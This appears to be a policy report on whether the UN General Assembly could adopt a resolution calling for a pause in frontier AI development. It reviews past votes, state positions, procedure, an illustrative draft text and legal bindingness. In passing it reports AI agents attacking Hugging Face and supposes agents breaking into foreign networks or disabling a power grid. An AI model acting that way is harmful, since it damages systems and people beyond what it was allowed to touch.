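The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a more general resolution on military AI. The 2025 version asked little of governments. It urged them to address the opportunities and dangers together, and provided for a three-day meeting in 2026. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5. The opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, which had voted for a similar text in 2024. The United States explained that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the American delegation still held a year later that the UN was the wrong place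 to debate military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.

Mexico's resolution on nuclear weapons is the most useful precedent, because it made a demand of the states that possess the technology. Mexico proposed the text in the First Committee in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Its partners were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). The Assembly "demands" in the first operative paragraph, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), that humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons, including any that contain AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

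The General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations reported that the nine votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed the text or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained.

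France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, although they had promised much the same thing in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments evidently judge such resolutions partly by whether they want the Assembly making demands about their most sensitive technology. Leading AI powers might therefore oppose a resolution calling for a pause even if they privately wanted one.

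The table gives the results in the order for, against, abstaining. "Committee" marks votes that took place before the full Assembly's decision.

| Text | Led by | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | No vote |
| 78/311, July 2024 | China | Capacity-building for developing countries | No vote |
| 79/325, August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica, as facilitators | Terms for the scientific panel and global dialogue | No vote |
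| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Austria | Dangers of weapons that choose their targets | 156–5–8 (committee) |
| Military AI, November 2025 | Netherlands and South Korea | International discussion of military AI | 166–5–5 (committee) |
| 80/23, December 2025 | Mexico | Human control of nuclear command | 118–9–44 |
| Appointments, February 2026 | Secretary-General, who nominated the members | Membership of the scientific panel | 117–2–2 |
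| Draft on the panel and dialogue, November 2026 | Russia | UN role in civilian AI, wider access | 79–57–42 or 47 (committee) |

### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 to call a meeting on AI during the Assembly's opening week. The Council had debated AI in 2023 and 2025, but according to the Center on International Cooperation, this was its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The meeting was a briefing, so members made statements but did not vote.

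Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said for the United States that rapid progress in AI "is not a reason to pause its further development" and did not justify new systems of international control either, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also insisted that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, in the Council or elsewhere, and offered diplomacy on emerging technology instead. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, and wanted cooperation to centre on sharing best practices.

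Kratsios thus rejected both the measure and the forum. Drafters can often meet objections to a measure by shortening it or adding exceptions, but those changes would not address the American objection to the forum. The day before, President Trump had said of AI in the Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his statement on the distribution of power. He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, and he criticised exclusive blocs that force other countries to choose one side's technology. He wanted large technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He also asked countries to promote open-source ecosystems, in which developers publish their models for others to use and adapt.

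CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, described the two positions as exact opposites, with China in favour of restrictions. That summary makes China sound closer to a pause than its ambassador was. Fu gave development and security equal importance. He called for a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, and mentioned technical standards, better laws and emergency responses. A country could adopt all of these while training ever larger models. His support for open source is also hard to reconcile with a pause, because a government can stop a company's next training run far more easily than it can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

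Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, consensual and confined to governments, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Two months later Russia asked the Assembly to affirm the UN's central role. The two positions are compatible because Russia wants the UN to host the discussion and governments to set the rules. This approach is hard to reconcile with a pause that applies everywhere.

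The invited speakers were more worried than most of the governments, but none is reported to have asked the Council for a pause. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI went furthest in principle, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Strictly applied, that condition could halt a project indefinitely. Altman also argued that governments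 accountable to the public should help shape the most important decisions, Hürriyet Daily News reported. His specific requests were more modest. He asked for common standards for frontier AI, quick and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats.

The fourth speaker was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the two Chinese developers were also expected to brief the Council, but neither appears in Xinhua's list of invited speakers. The Council therefore heard about the dangers of frontier AI from the heads of American companies but not from their Chinese counterparts.

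### China and its dialogue with the United States

In July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, China's ambassador at the time, Zhang Jun, said that humanity must have the ability to press the "pause button" at critical moments. China also warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse". Campaigners seeking Chinese support for a pause resolution would probably start with the "pause button" remark, but these phrases don't commit China to much. Zhang was talking about keeping AI under control and evaluating systems throughout their lives. In that context, a pause button is a safeguard for emergencies, and he did not suggest that developers should stop now.

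Since then China has put more weight on access. It led the capacity-building resolution in 2024, and when the Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, China urged the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". According to Mills's *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026), China published a "Xiong'an Vision" for global governance in October 2026, which favours UN-centred regulation of AI and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. It has also continued to address safety. Chinese authorities issued the third version of their AI safety governance framework on 14 September, and Fu told the Council that humans must always make the final decision in the military use of AI, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reported. Ten months before his statement, China had declined to vote for Mexico's text on human control of nuclear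 command.

China's interests explain the combination fairly well. China can win majorities at the UN, where the United States is often alone, so it gains by asking for UN rules that the United States refuses. It also wants to catch up with American laboratories and to sell or give its models to other countries. A general commitment to safety helps China at the UN without hindering those plans, whereas a compute cap might keep it in second place.

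The United States and China have meanwhile opened their own channel on AI. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting, and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In its statement, Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

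The Center on International Cooperation fairly describes the result as a narrow deal on incidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a working channel could stop the two governments from mistaking it for an attack, but it would not limit what either side trains. The dialogue still matters more to the prospects of a pause than most Assembly votes, because these two governments have jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. The United States agreed to discuss AI privately with one rival, though it refuses to let the UN turn such a conversation into governance. The talks may also give China a reason for caution in the Assembly, since it would have to weigh the appeal of voting for a text that embarrassed Washington against the risk of upsetting talks it wants to continue.

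### Europe and the coalition led by Finland and Norway

European governments talk about frontier risk more readily than either superpower, and they are also the most careful about the form of any UN action. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, which, taken literally, is an argument for pacing development. He also urged states to draw up rules together within the UN. But France's president wants his country in the race to build frontier models, and France voted against the nuclear-command resolution, so it may not support a common rule that stops French developers.

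The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments must not leave it to technology companies to protect the public. He wanted AI companies to be transparent and governments to be better prepared for accidents, and he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. This shows that Britain expects to make progress through the G20, a small group of large economies that includes the United States and China and does not depend on a vote of 193 states.

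Finland and Norway have gathered a coalition of 22 states behind their declaration on frontier AI, which calls for independent evaluators. These states could accept a resolution on testing and incident reporting without changing their position, but a pause would go well beyond what they have endorsed. Norway's vote against the Russian draft also shows that a government can care a great deal about frontier safety and still oppose an AI text in the Assembly when it distrusts the sponsor or the process.

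### Developing countries and the fear of exclusion

Most developing countries first raise the danger of being left out. Mills cites a finding by the UN's advisory body on AI that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the global South, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China in February 2026, asked for international frameworks that would guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping the rules. Uruguay also regretted that the United States had called a vote. Iran wanted the panel to hear from developing countries, and Cuba said in November that they needed a meaningful role in creating AI as well as in governing it.

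The Group of 77 has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the Assembly, so no contested AI text can win broad support without a large part of it. The demand for inclusion could help or harm a pause resolution. One argument for a resolution is that a few companies in two countries are taking risks on everyone's behalf, and the Assembly is the one place where all other countries can object with an equal vote. President Lula of Brazil made a similar argument in September when he condemned technology companies for promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN. He called it an "unforgivable historical omission" not to address regulation.

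On the other hand, a government that has spent years asking for computing power and expertise may not want to vote for a limit on them. A high compute cap would leave nearly all developing countries free to carry out their current plans, since few of them have anyone who could reach it. It would still be politically difficult, because it would bar them from ever building what the leaders already have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made developing countries a similar offer, letting five states keep weapons that the other parties must forgo. A pause resolution that did not address access to computing power and expertise would invite the comparison.

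### Who might sponsor, oppose or abstain

No government has announced how it would vote on a pause, so any forecast must be inferred from speeches and votes on other texts. The forecast also depends on the wording, because some states would support a resolution that "calls for conditions that would allow a pause" but not one that "calls for an immediate halt."

The most likely sponsors are small and middle-sized states that have no frontier laboratory and are used to leading disarmament texts. Mexico and Austria are the most likely of these, since both helped lead the nuclear-command resolution and Austria also leads the one on autonomous weapons. Malta and Kiribati might join them. El Salvador and Costa Rica are harder to judge. El Salvador also backed Mexico's text, but it co-chairs the global dialogue, and Costa Rica helped negotiate the resolution that created the dialogue, so either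 might hesitate to start a dispute that could damage it. Barbados has a stake in AI safety after hosting the Bridgetown summit, though its government asked there for a framework rather than a halt. Brazil would have more influence than any of these states, but Lula's complaint is about unregulated companies, and Brazil's support would probably depend on what the text said about access.

The United States would almost certainly vote against a pause resolution. It has explicitly rejected a pause, and it opposed even the membership of an advisory panel. Israel, Argentina and Paraguay have each sided with it on at least one of the recent AI votes and might do so again. Russia would probably oppose a text that went beyond national control of AI, or abstain if most developing countries supported it. France and the United Kingdom could either oppose the resolution or abstain, given their vote on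 nuclear command and their own AI ambitions.

China would most likely abstain, as it did on Mexico's text, which would let it keep its reputation as a friend of UN governance without accepting a limit on its own developers. It might vote in favour if the resolution asked for restraint mainly from whoever was ahead or included generous provisions on access, and against if the text named a compute cap that Chinese companies were about to reach. India also abstained on the nuclear text and supported the Russian draft on access, which suggests similar caution. Most European Union members, along with Norway, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, would probably try to turn the pause into a request for testing and independent evaluation, and then abstain.

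That leaves the many developing countries that have not declared a view on frontier AI, and their votes would decide the size of the majority. The 118 votes for Mexico's nuclear text are a reasonable ceiling. Its demand affected only a handful of states, and none of them had to give up a weapon. A pause would affect every country that hopes to develop advanced AI, and the United States would have a stronger reason to lobby against it, so a first attempt would probably receive fewer votes. It could still pass, since the Russian draft got through its committee with 79 votes.

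## How would a pause resolution be written and adopted?

A pause resolution needs a member state to sponsor it, a place on the General Assembly's agenda and more votes for than against. If the Assembly treats it as a recommendation on peace and security, it needs at least twice as many votes for as against. No state has a veto. Choosing the wording is harder than following the procedure, because details that make the request clearer also give some governments a reason to refuse it.

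### Getting onto the agenda

Campaigners can't submit a draft because only UN member states can co-sponsor one. The exceptions are Palestine, on Middle Eastern questions, and the Holy See, on texts that mention it.

The sponsor also needs an agenda item, which any member may propose under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025). The Secretary-General sends out the provisional agenda at least 60 days before the session opens in September, and members can add items to a supplementary list until 30 days before the opening. For the 2027 session, those dates fall in early July and early August. The sponsor attaches a memorandum explaining the item and, if possible, a draft resolution.

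A steering group called the General Committee then recommends whether to include the item. The five permanent members of the Security Council hold seats on it, so the United States and China would both have a say. The committee may debate a proposal's merits only as far as that recommendation requires. The Assembly makes the final decision.

A government that wants to move quickly can propose an "important and urgent" item during a session. The Assembly admits the item by simple majority, but normally considers it only after seven days have passed and a committee has reported on it. Tony Oweke, who helped secure the UN's AI panel and dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's mission, told Stokel-Walker that members can introduce resolutions at any time. He also said that the Assembly could review both the panel and the dialogue in 2027 or 2028. A sponsor could try to add a pause to that review, but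 this might endanger the two bodies, which most members want to keep.

### First Committee, Second Committee or plenary

Most drafts go through one of the Assembly's six main committees before they reach the plenary, the formal meeting of the whole Assembly.

In the First Committee, a pause resolution would be considered by diplomats who negotiate about weapons and verification every year. In its 2025 text on autonomous weapons, the committee asked the parties to an existing weapons convention to complete the elements of a new agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Frontier AI has no comparable negotiation that a resolution could advance. The committee is also badly divided. It put 49 of its 63 texts to recorded votes in 2025, the United Nations reported.

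The Second Committee treats AI as an economic development issue. A sponsor could combine the pause with an offer of computing power and training, which many developing countries want. But the committee's economic remit is poorly suited to military AI, and a developer can sell the same general-purpose model to a hospital and a defence ministry.

A draft can also go directly to the plenary, as the American resolution of 2024 did. Nine civil society groups complained in ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development* that this bypassed the usual collaborative process in committee. They also objected that the text separated civilian from military AI without a standard for telling them apart. The plenary still seems the best route for a pause, because the sponsor would not have to present frontier AI as either a weapon or a development tool. The sponsor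 would, however, have to make a special effort to consult small delegations.

### Negotiation, co-sponsors and money

The sponsor circulates a first version, which diplomats call a zero draft, and invites other delegations to informal consultations, where they go through it paragraph by paragraph. The sponsor decides which changes to make. In its guidelines for the session that began in 2023, the United Nations set aside five days after submission, including four working days to process the text.

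According to the United Nations, states can co-sponsor a resolution through an electronic system or, until it is adopted, by pressing a button in the Assembly Hall. The first printed version lists the states that joined before submission. For a pause resolution, the mix of co-sponsors would matter more than the number, because a list with Mexico, Kenya and Austria on it would be harder to dismiss as one bloc's project than a much longer list from a single region.

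According to UNITAR, the UN's training institute, the Assembly cannot vote on a draft that would cost the UN money until its budget committee, the Fifth Committee, has examined the effect on the budget. For example, a text on international tax cooperation came with a separate statement of its budget implications (United Nations, *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*). Asking the existing scientific panel for a report would probably cost little, while a new body to monitor training runs would cost far more. A cash crisis has already pushed the UN into reviewing its budgets and mandates (Gaston, 2026, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*), so sponsors would do well to use existing bodies.

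### How opponents could stop it

A committee needs only a simple majority to recommend a draft to the plenary. The same 193 states vote again there, and governments have time to lobby one another between the two votes. The plenary can also be slow. In December 2025, it postponed some of the Third Committee's texts because of disputes over an amendment, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

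The rules of procedure give opponents several ways to defeat a draft without voting against it. They could move that the Assembly has no competence to adopt it, and members would have to decide that question before voting on the text. The United States has already said that the AI panel exceeds the UN's competence. Such a motion would probably fail, since the Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope. A motion to adjourn the debate is a greater threat to the draft. The Assembly votes on it immediately after at most five short speeches, and a simple majority is enough. Governments that would rather not take a public position on a pause might welcome the delay.

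Amendments may be the greatest threat to a pause resolution. The Assembly votes on them before the draft itself, starting with the one furthest from the original. If a European government moved to replace "pause" with "independent evaluation" and won, the sponsor would be left with a resolution on testing. It couldn't withdraw the text, because a sponsor can't withdraw a proposal once it has been amended or voting on it has begun. A careful sponsor would count the votes on likely amendments beforehand and withdraw the draft if it expected to lose. If the Assembly rejects the draft, reconsidering it in the same session requires a two-thirds majority.

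### Simple majority or two thirds

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security. Most other questions need only a simple majority. Abstentions and absences don't count towards either threshold, but a majority of members must be present for any decision.

The Russian draft on AI received 79 votes to 57 in the Second Committee, or 58.1 per cent of the votes cast. The same result in the plenary would pass by simple majority but fail if a two-thirds majority were required, which would take 91 of the 136 votes.

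A sponsor with those numbers could close the gap in three ways:

- Persuade 12 opponents to vote in favour, making the result 91 to 45.
- Persuade 18 opponents to abstain, making it 79 to 39.
- Win over 35 of the states that abstained, making it 114 to 57.

Under the two-thirds rule, each vote against cancels two votes in favour, so persuading a hostile government to abstain helps as much as two new supporters. Mexico's resolution on nuclear command, with 118 votes to 9, would have cleared either threshold easily.

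The voting threshold for a pause resolution is open to argument. A text about sustainable development and safe innovation would probably need only a simple majority. A text warning of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control would look much more like a recommendation on peace and security, which needs a two-thirds majority. If members disagreed about the threshold, the Assembly's President could rule on it, and a simple majority could overturn the ruling. The sponsor may have to choose between using its most persuasive reason for a pause and needing only a simple majority.

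The higher threshold has one advantage for the sponsor, because amendments to a text on an important question also need a two-thirds majority. A vote of 68 to 60 could replace "pause" with "independent evaluation" under the simple majority rule, but not under the two-thirds rule.

### Calling a special session

Article 20 of the Charter allows the Assembly to hold special sessions outside its regular calendar. The Assembly can set a date for one itself, and the Security Council or a majority of members can request one. Any member government can also ask the Secretary-General to consult the others about holding one. If a majority agree within 30 days, the session must open within 15 days.

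The Charter does not restrict the subject of a special session, so AI could easily qualify. The difficulty is getting enough governments to respond, because a request needs 97 of the 193 members to agree and silence has the same effect as a refusal. The 79 states that supported the Russian draft won that vote, but they would have been too few to request a session. A sponsor with similar support would do better to have the Assembly set the session's date by resolution, since abstentions would not count.

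An emergency special session is quicker but harder to justify. The Assembly created the procedure in its Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can request a session, which must open within 24 hours. The Assembly then goes straight to a plenary meeting.

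Frontier AI did not meet those conditions in late November 2026. The Council had held a briefing on AI safety but had not voted on a pause, so no veto had blocked one. A sponsor would first need a Council member to table a draft, win nine votes for it and draw a veto, or at least a clear threat of one. A draft that won only six votes would fail for lack of support, so the sponsor could hardly argue that a veto had blocked it.

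The sponsor would also have to show a threat to the peace. An incident in which AI agents disabled another country's power grid would support that claim much better than the general pace of development. Even then, as Gaston notes, the 1950 resolution gives the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter, so a pause adopted in an emergency session would still be a recommendation. The main benefit of an emergency session is speed, which is of limited use for a text that may take months to negotiate. But the Assembly can adjourn the session and reconvene it later without needing another Security Council veto, so members could return to the subject as events developed.

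The General Assembly usually waits for the Security Council. Gaston and colleagues examined 45 conflicts and crises, and in 33 of them the Assembly adopted a resolution only after the Council had acted or an actual or threatened veto had blocked it. A sponsor who wants to avoid that delay has another reason to use a regular or special session.

### What the text must settle

A resolution has a preamble, which gives the reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which contain the requests and decisions. For a pause resolution to be more than a statement of concern, its operative paragraphs have to answer five questions.

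A sponsor would have to decide whom the resolution addresses. The American resolution of 2024 called on "other stakeholders" as well as states, so a pause resolution could also address AI companies, but only governments can make companies stop. Addressing all member states sounds fair, but most of them have no frontier development to pause. The resolution could instead address only the states that host frontier developers, which would make it clearer who must act but would single out the United States and China.

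The drafters have to specify whether the resolution would stop only new training or also the improvement, release and sale of existing models. A limit on new training alone is the easiest to defend. The drafters could put a compute threshold in an annex. If they leave the threshold to a later expert group, they may gain votes, but nobody will know what to stop until the group reports.

The pause could last for a fixed period or until developers meet set conditions. A fixed period would reassure governments that the pause won't become a ban, but the sponsor would have to win another vote to extend it. Conditions suit the purpose better, since the pause is meant to wait for safeguards, but somebody would have to judge whether developers had met them. The scientific panel could advise, though its members may disagree and states could ignore its advice. A twelve-month pause followed by a review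 would fit the Assembly's annual calendar.

The resolution should exempt the use of existing systems and repairs to security faults. Military AI is the hardest case. Exempting it might reduce opposition from the major powers, but a company could then continue its largest training run under a defence contract. A pause that covered military AI would be more coherent but would probably lose votes.

The cheapest reporting arrangement is for governments to write to the Secretary-General, who summarises their submissions for the Assembly. The public would then have a record of each government's claims, but nobody could check them without further access. An independent assessment by the scientific panel would be more useful but might need funding, and the panel has no power to inspect data centres.

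### "Calls upon", "urges" and "decides"

The paragraphs below are the author's own illustration. No government or campaign group has proposed them.

> *The General Assembly,*
>
> 1. *Calls upon* all Member States, for twelve months from the adoption of the present resolution, to prevent developers under their jurisdiction from starting to train any general-purpose AI system above the threshold in the annex;
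>
> 2. *Affirms* that paragraph 1 does not apply to the use, repair or safety testing of existing systems, or to systems built for a single medical or scientific purpose;
>
> 3. *Urges* Member States that host developers of the systems described in paragraph 1 to report to the Secretary-General within ninety days on the steps they have taken, and to allow independent experts to check those reports;
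>
> 4. *Decides* to include in the provisional agenda of its next session an item entitled "Pause in frontier AI development", and *requests* the Secretary-General to submit a report under that item.

"Calls upon" and "urges" both introduce recommendations and differ only in tone. Diplomats generally read "calls upon" as a firm request and "urges" as a more pressing one. "Invites" and "encourages" are milder, and "demands" is harsher. The Assembly instead uses "decides" for things it can do itself, such as setting its agenda or creating a body.

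| Verb | Use in the illustration | Where it may gain votes | Where it may lose votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls upon | Asks every state to stop new training | States that want equal treatment | Frontier AI powers, and developing countries that fear a permanent limit |
| Urges | Presses host states to report and admit experts | States without laboratories that want information | The United States and China, which would bear most of the burden |
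| Decides | Brings the subject back next session | States that want a review before any extension | States that want the UN to leave AI alone |

The General Assembly cannot bind Member States to a pause by writing "*Decides* that all Member States shall pause frontier AI development" instead of "calls upon" them to do so. The stronger-sounding wording would also help opponents argue that the Assembly was exceeding its powers, and it might drive away governments that would have accepted "calls upon".

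### How much to give up for votes

Sponsors usually win consensus by removing whatever a government objects to. The 2024 American resolution asked states to stop using some AI systems and still passed without a vote, but its human rights test was loose enough for each government to decide that its own systems were acceptable. A pause above a stated threshold would leave much less room for interpretation, so it would attract more opposition even if the resolution used a gentler verb.

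Consensus may no longer be possible, whatever a sponsor concedes. In 2025 the Second Committee had to vote on a text about consumer product safety, which passed 171 to 2 with one abstention, according to the United Nations. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) lists a vote of 150 to 1, with one abstention, on International Coffee Day. EconoTimes reported that the Second Committee took recorded votes on 12 of its 13 texts on the day it approved the Russian AI draft. A sponsor who removed the pause to win unanimity could easily end up with a weak text and a contested vote.

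Concessions can persuade opponents to abstain, but the sponsor has to decide which ones would leave the request meaningful. Shortening the pause is better than being vague about what it covers. A six-month halt to a defined kind of training might be too short for much safety work, but everyone could see which governments had acted on it. If the text asked only for "appropriate restraint", every government could claim to be complying already.

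Members can also ask for separate votes on individual paragraphs. In 2025, delegations in the First Committee requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of them. In the illustration, a government that supported reporting but opposed a pause could vote against paragraph 1 and then for the resolution as a whole. Separate votes might produce a larger final majority, but the pause paragraph would first have to pass on its own. If the Assembly were treating the text as an important question, that paragraph would need a two-thirds majority, as would the whole resolution.

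## Could the resolution bind China or any other state that rejects it?

A General Assembly resolution calling for a pause would not legally oblige China or any other state to comply, including those that voted for it. International law can impose duties on a reluctant government in other ways, and a resolution might contribute to one or two of them, but none would bind China or the United States to a pause that it firmly opposed.

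### What the Charter lets the Assembly do

Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter give the Assembly the power to make recommendations. Article 11 extends this power to peace and security, including the principles of disarmament, though the Assembly must refer questions that need action to the Security Council. Article 14 lets the Assembly recommend measures for any situation likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations, which is broad enough to cover frontier AI. In 1945 the drafters made the Council's decisions binding through Article 25, so they could have given the Assembly a similar power over its members' policies, but they did not.

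Opponents might also argue that the Assembly has no authority to make the request. Article 12 of the UN Charter bars it from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. The Council's meeting on AI in September 2026 would probably not be an obstacle. According to Gaston, the two bodies now routinely consider the same matters in parallel, and the International Court of Justice has accepted the practice. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. But a request is hardly an intervention, and AI agents that can break into computers abroad are not a purely domestic matter.

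The Assembly's binding powers concern the UN itself, chiefly its budget under Article 17. A member whose arrears reach two full years' contributions loses its vote under Article 19, unless the Assembly finds that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. In a 1962 opinion on the UN's expenses, the Court held that some Assembly decisions have "dispositive force and effect", meaning that they settle a matter rather than advise on it. Gaston gives the creation of new bodies as an example, but adds that a peace operation still needs the consent of the state where it deploys. The Assembly could likewise create an AI inspectorate and charge China and the United States their share of the cost, but neither would have to let inspectors into a data centre.

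The Assembly can also recommend that states put pressure on one another. Gaston and colleagues record that in its 2024–25 session it recommended that members adopt sanctions against Israel. Each government remained free to decide whether to do so. A pause resolution could similarly ask members to restrict trade with countries that kept training frontier models, but it would not oblige them to.

Voting for a recommendation does not legally commit a government to follow it. A government could vote for a pause in December and license a larger training run in January without breaking any legal obligation under the resolution. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice, argued in a 1955 case about South West Africa that a state must at least consider such a recommendation in good faith. Even on that view, the state may then refuse to follow it.

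A state can bind itself through a separate public promise. In 1974 the Court held France to its leaders' statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although France had signed nothing. A Chinese or American leader who announced a pause in words that showed an intention to be legally bound could create a similar obligation. That obligation would come from the government's own voluntary promise rather than from the Assembly's resolution.

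### Could a pause become customary law?

Customary international law can bind a state that has not signed a treaty on the subject. It consists of rules that states generally follow believing that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that the Assembly created in 1947, has adopted 16 conclusions on how to tell whether such a rule exists. They are in the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018).

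Under Conclusion 12, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can provide evidence of a rule or help one develop. Anyone claiming that custom required a pause would have to prove separately that states generally do pause and that they do so because they believe the law requires it.

Votes and speeches can count both as state practice and as evidence that states accept a rule as law, but evidence of actual restraint would be hard to find. The conduct of private companies is not state practice, so the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on some of their own work in 2026 do not count. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that inaction counts only when a state deliberately refrains, and that the states involved should include some that had an opportunity to apply the rule. If 150 governments supported a pause but none had a frontier developer on its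 territory, their restraint would prove very little because they would have nothing to stop.

The conduct of China and the United States would matter more. The Commission considers it indispensable to examine "specially affected States", those most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For a rule on foreign investment, these include both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. A rule on frontier training would similarly concern the countries that host developers and those exposed to accidents.

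Supporters of a pause could reply that every country is exposed to the risks of frontier AI, so China and the United States deserve no special weight. The International Law Commission accepts that a rule may affect all states equally, and says that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power. This counts against the idea that either country has a formal veto over customary law, but their conduct would still matter. The International Court of Justice requires state practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform", and it could hardly be uniform while the countries with most of the world's frontier developers let them continue.

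Open refusal does more damage to an emerging rule than cheating. The commentary notes that a breach need not prevent a rule from forming, especially if the state denies the breach or says it supports the rule. Conduct that other states don't know about cannot count as practice. China would therefore make the rule less likely by openly refusing to pause, but if it publicly accepted a legal duty to pause and secretly kept training, its public position would help the rule develop, at least until someone found out.

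### Thirty years of resolutions against nuclear weapons

The closest test of whether repeated Assembly resolutions can produce such a rule concerns nuclear weapons. In 1961 the Assembly declared that using them would violate the Charter, and by 1991 it had adopted at least six more resolutions saying so. In 1994 it asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of these weapons. The Court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which gives the Court's view of the law but does not bind states.

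The judges accepted that Assembly resolutions "may sometimes have normative value". Depending on its content and how it was adopted, a resolution can be important evidence of a rule, and a series of them can show a shared legal belief developing. The judges found that the resolutions they considered showed deep concern about nuclear weapons but not a general belief that the law prohibited their use, because several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions.

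The Court also noted that in 1961 the Assembly had applied general rules of warfare to nuclear weapons, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban already existed. The Assembly had also asked states year after year to conclude a convention prohibiting the use of these weapons. To the Court, this showed that a large part of the world wanted a new prohibition.

The Court also could not conclude from 50 years without nuclear war that states believed using nuclear weapons was illegal, because governments were too divided on the question. Some states argued that they had always reserved the right to use these weapons in self-defence and that the circumstances for doing so had fortunately not arisen.

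A pause resolution would start from a weaker position because frontier developers have no comparable record of restraint. A text that "calls upon" states to pause is not a statement that the law already requires a pause. The United States would also almost certainly vote against the resolution. If the text included a call for treaty negotiations, opponents could cite that as a sign that no rule existed yet. A sponsor might instead write that states "have a duty" to prevent dangerous training, but governments that would tolerate a request might vote against a statement of law.

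Some resolutions have carried more legal weight. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice relied partly on the Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration as evidence that states accepted the ban on the use of force as customary law. The Assembly adopted that declaration by consensus, and the ban was already in the UN Charter. A pause resolution is unlikely to have either advantage.

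Under Conclusion 8, a customary rule can form without the practice lasting any particular length of time, as long as the practice is general. If China and the United States both ordered their developers to stop after a disaster and said that the law required it, other governments might follow and a rule could emerge quickly. In that case, though, the rule would not be binding either country against its will.

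### Persistent objectors

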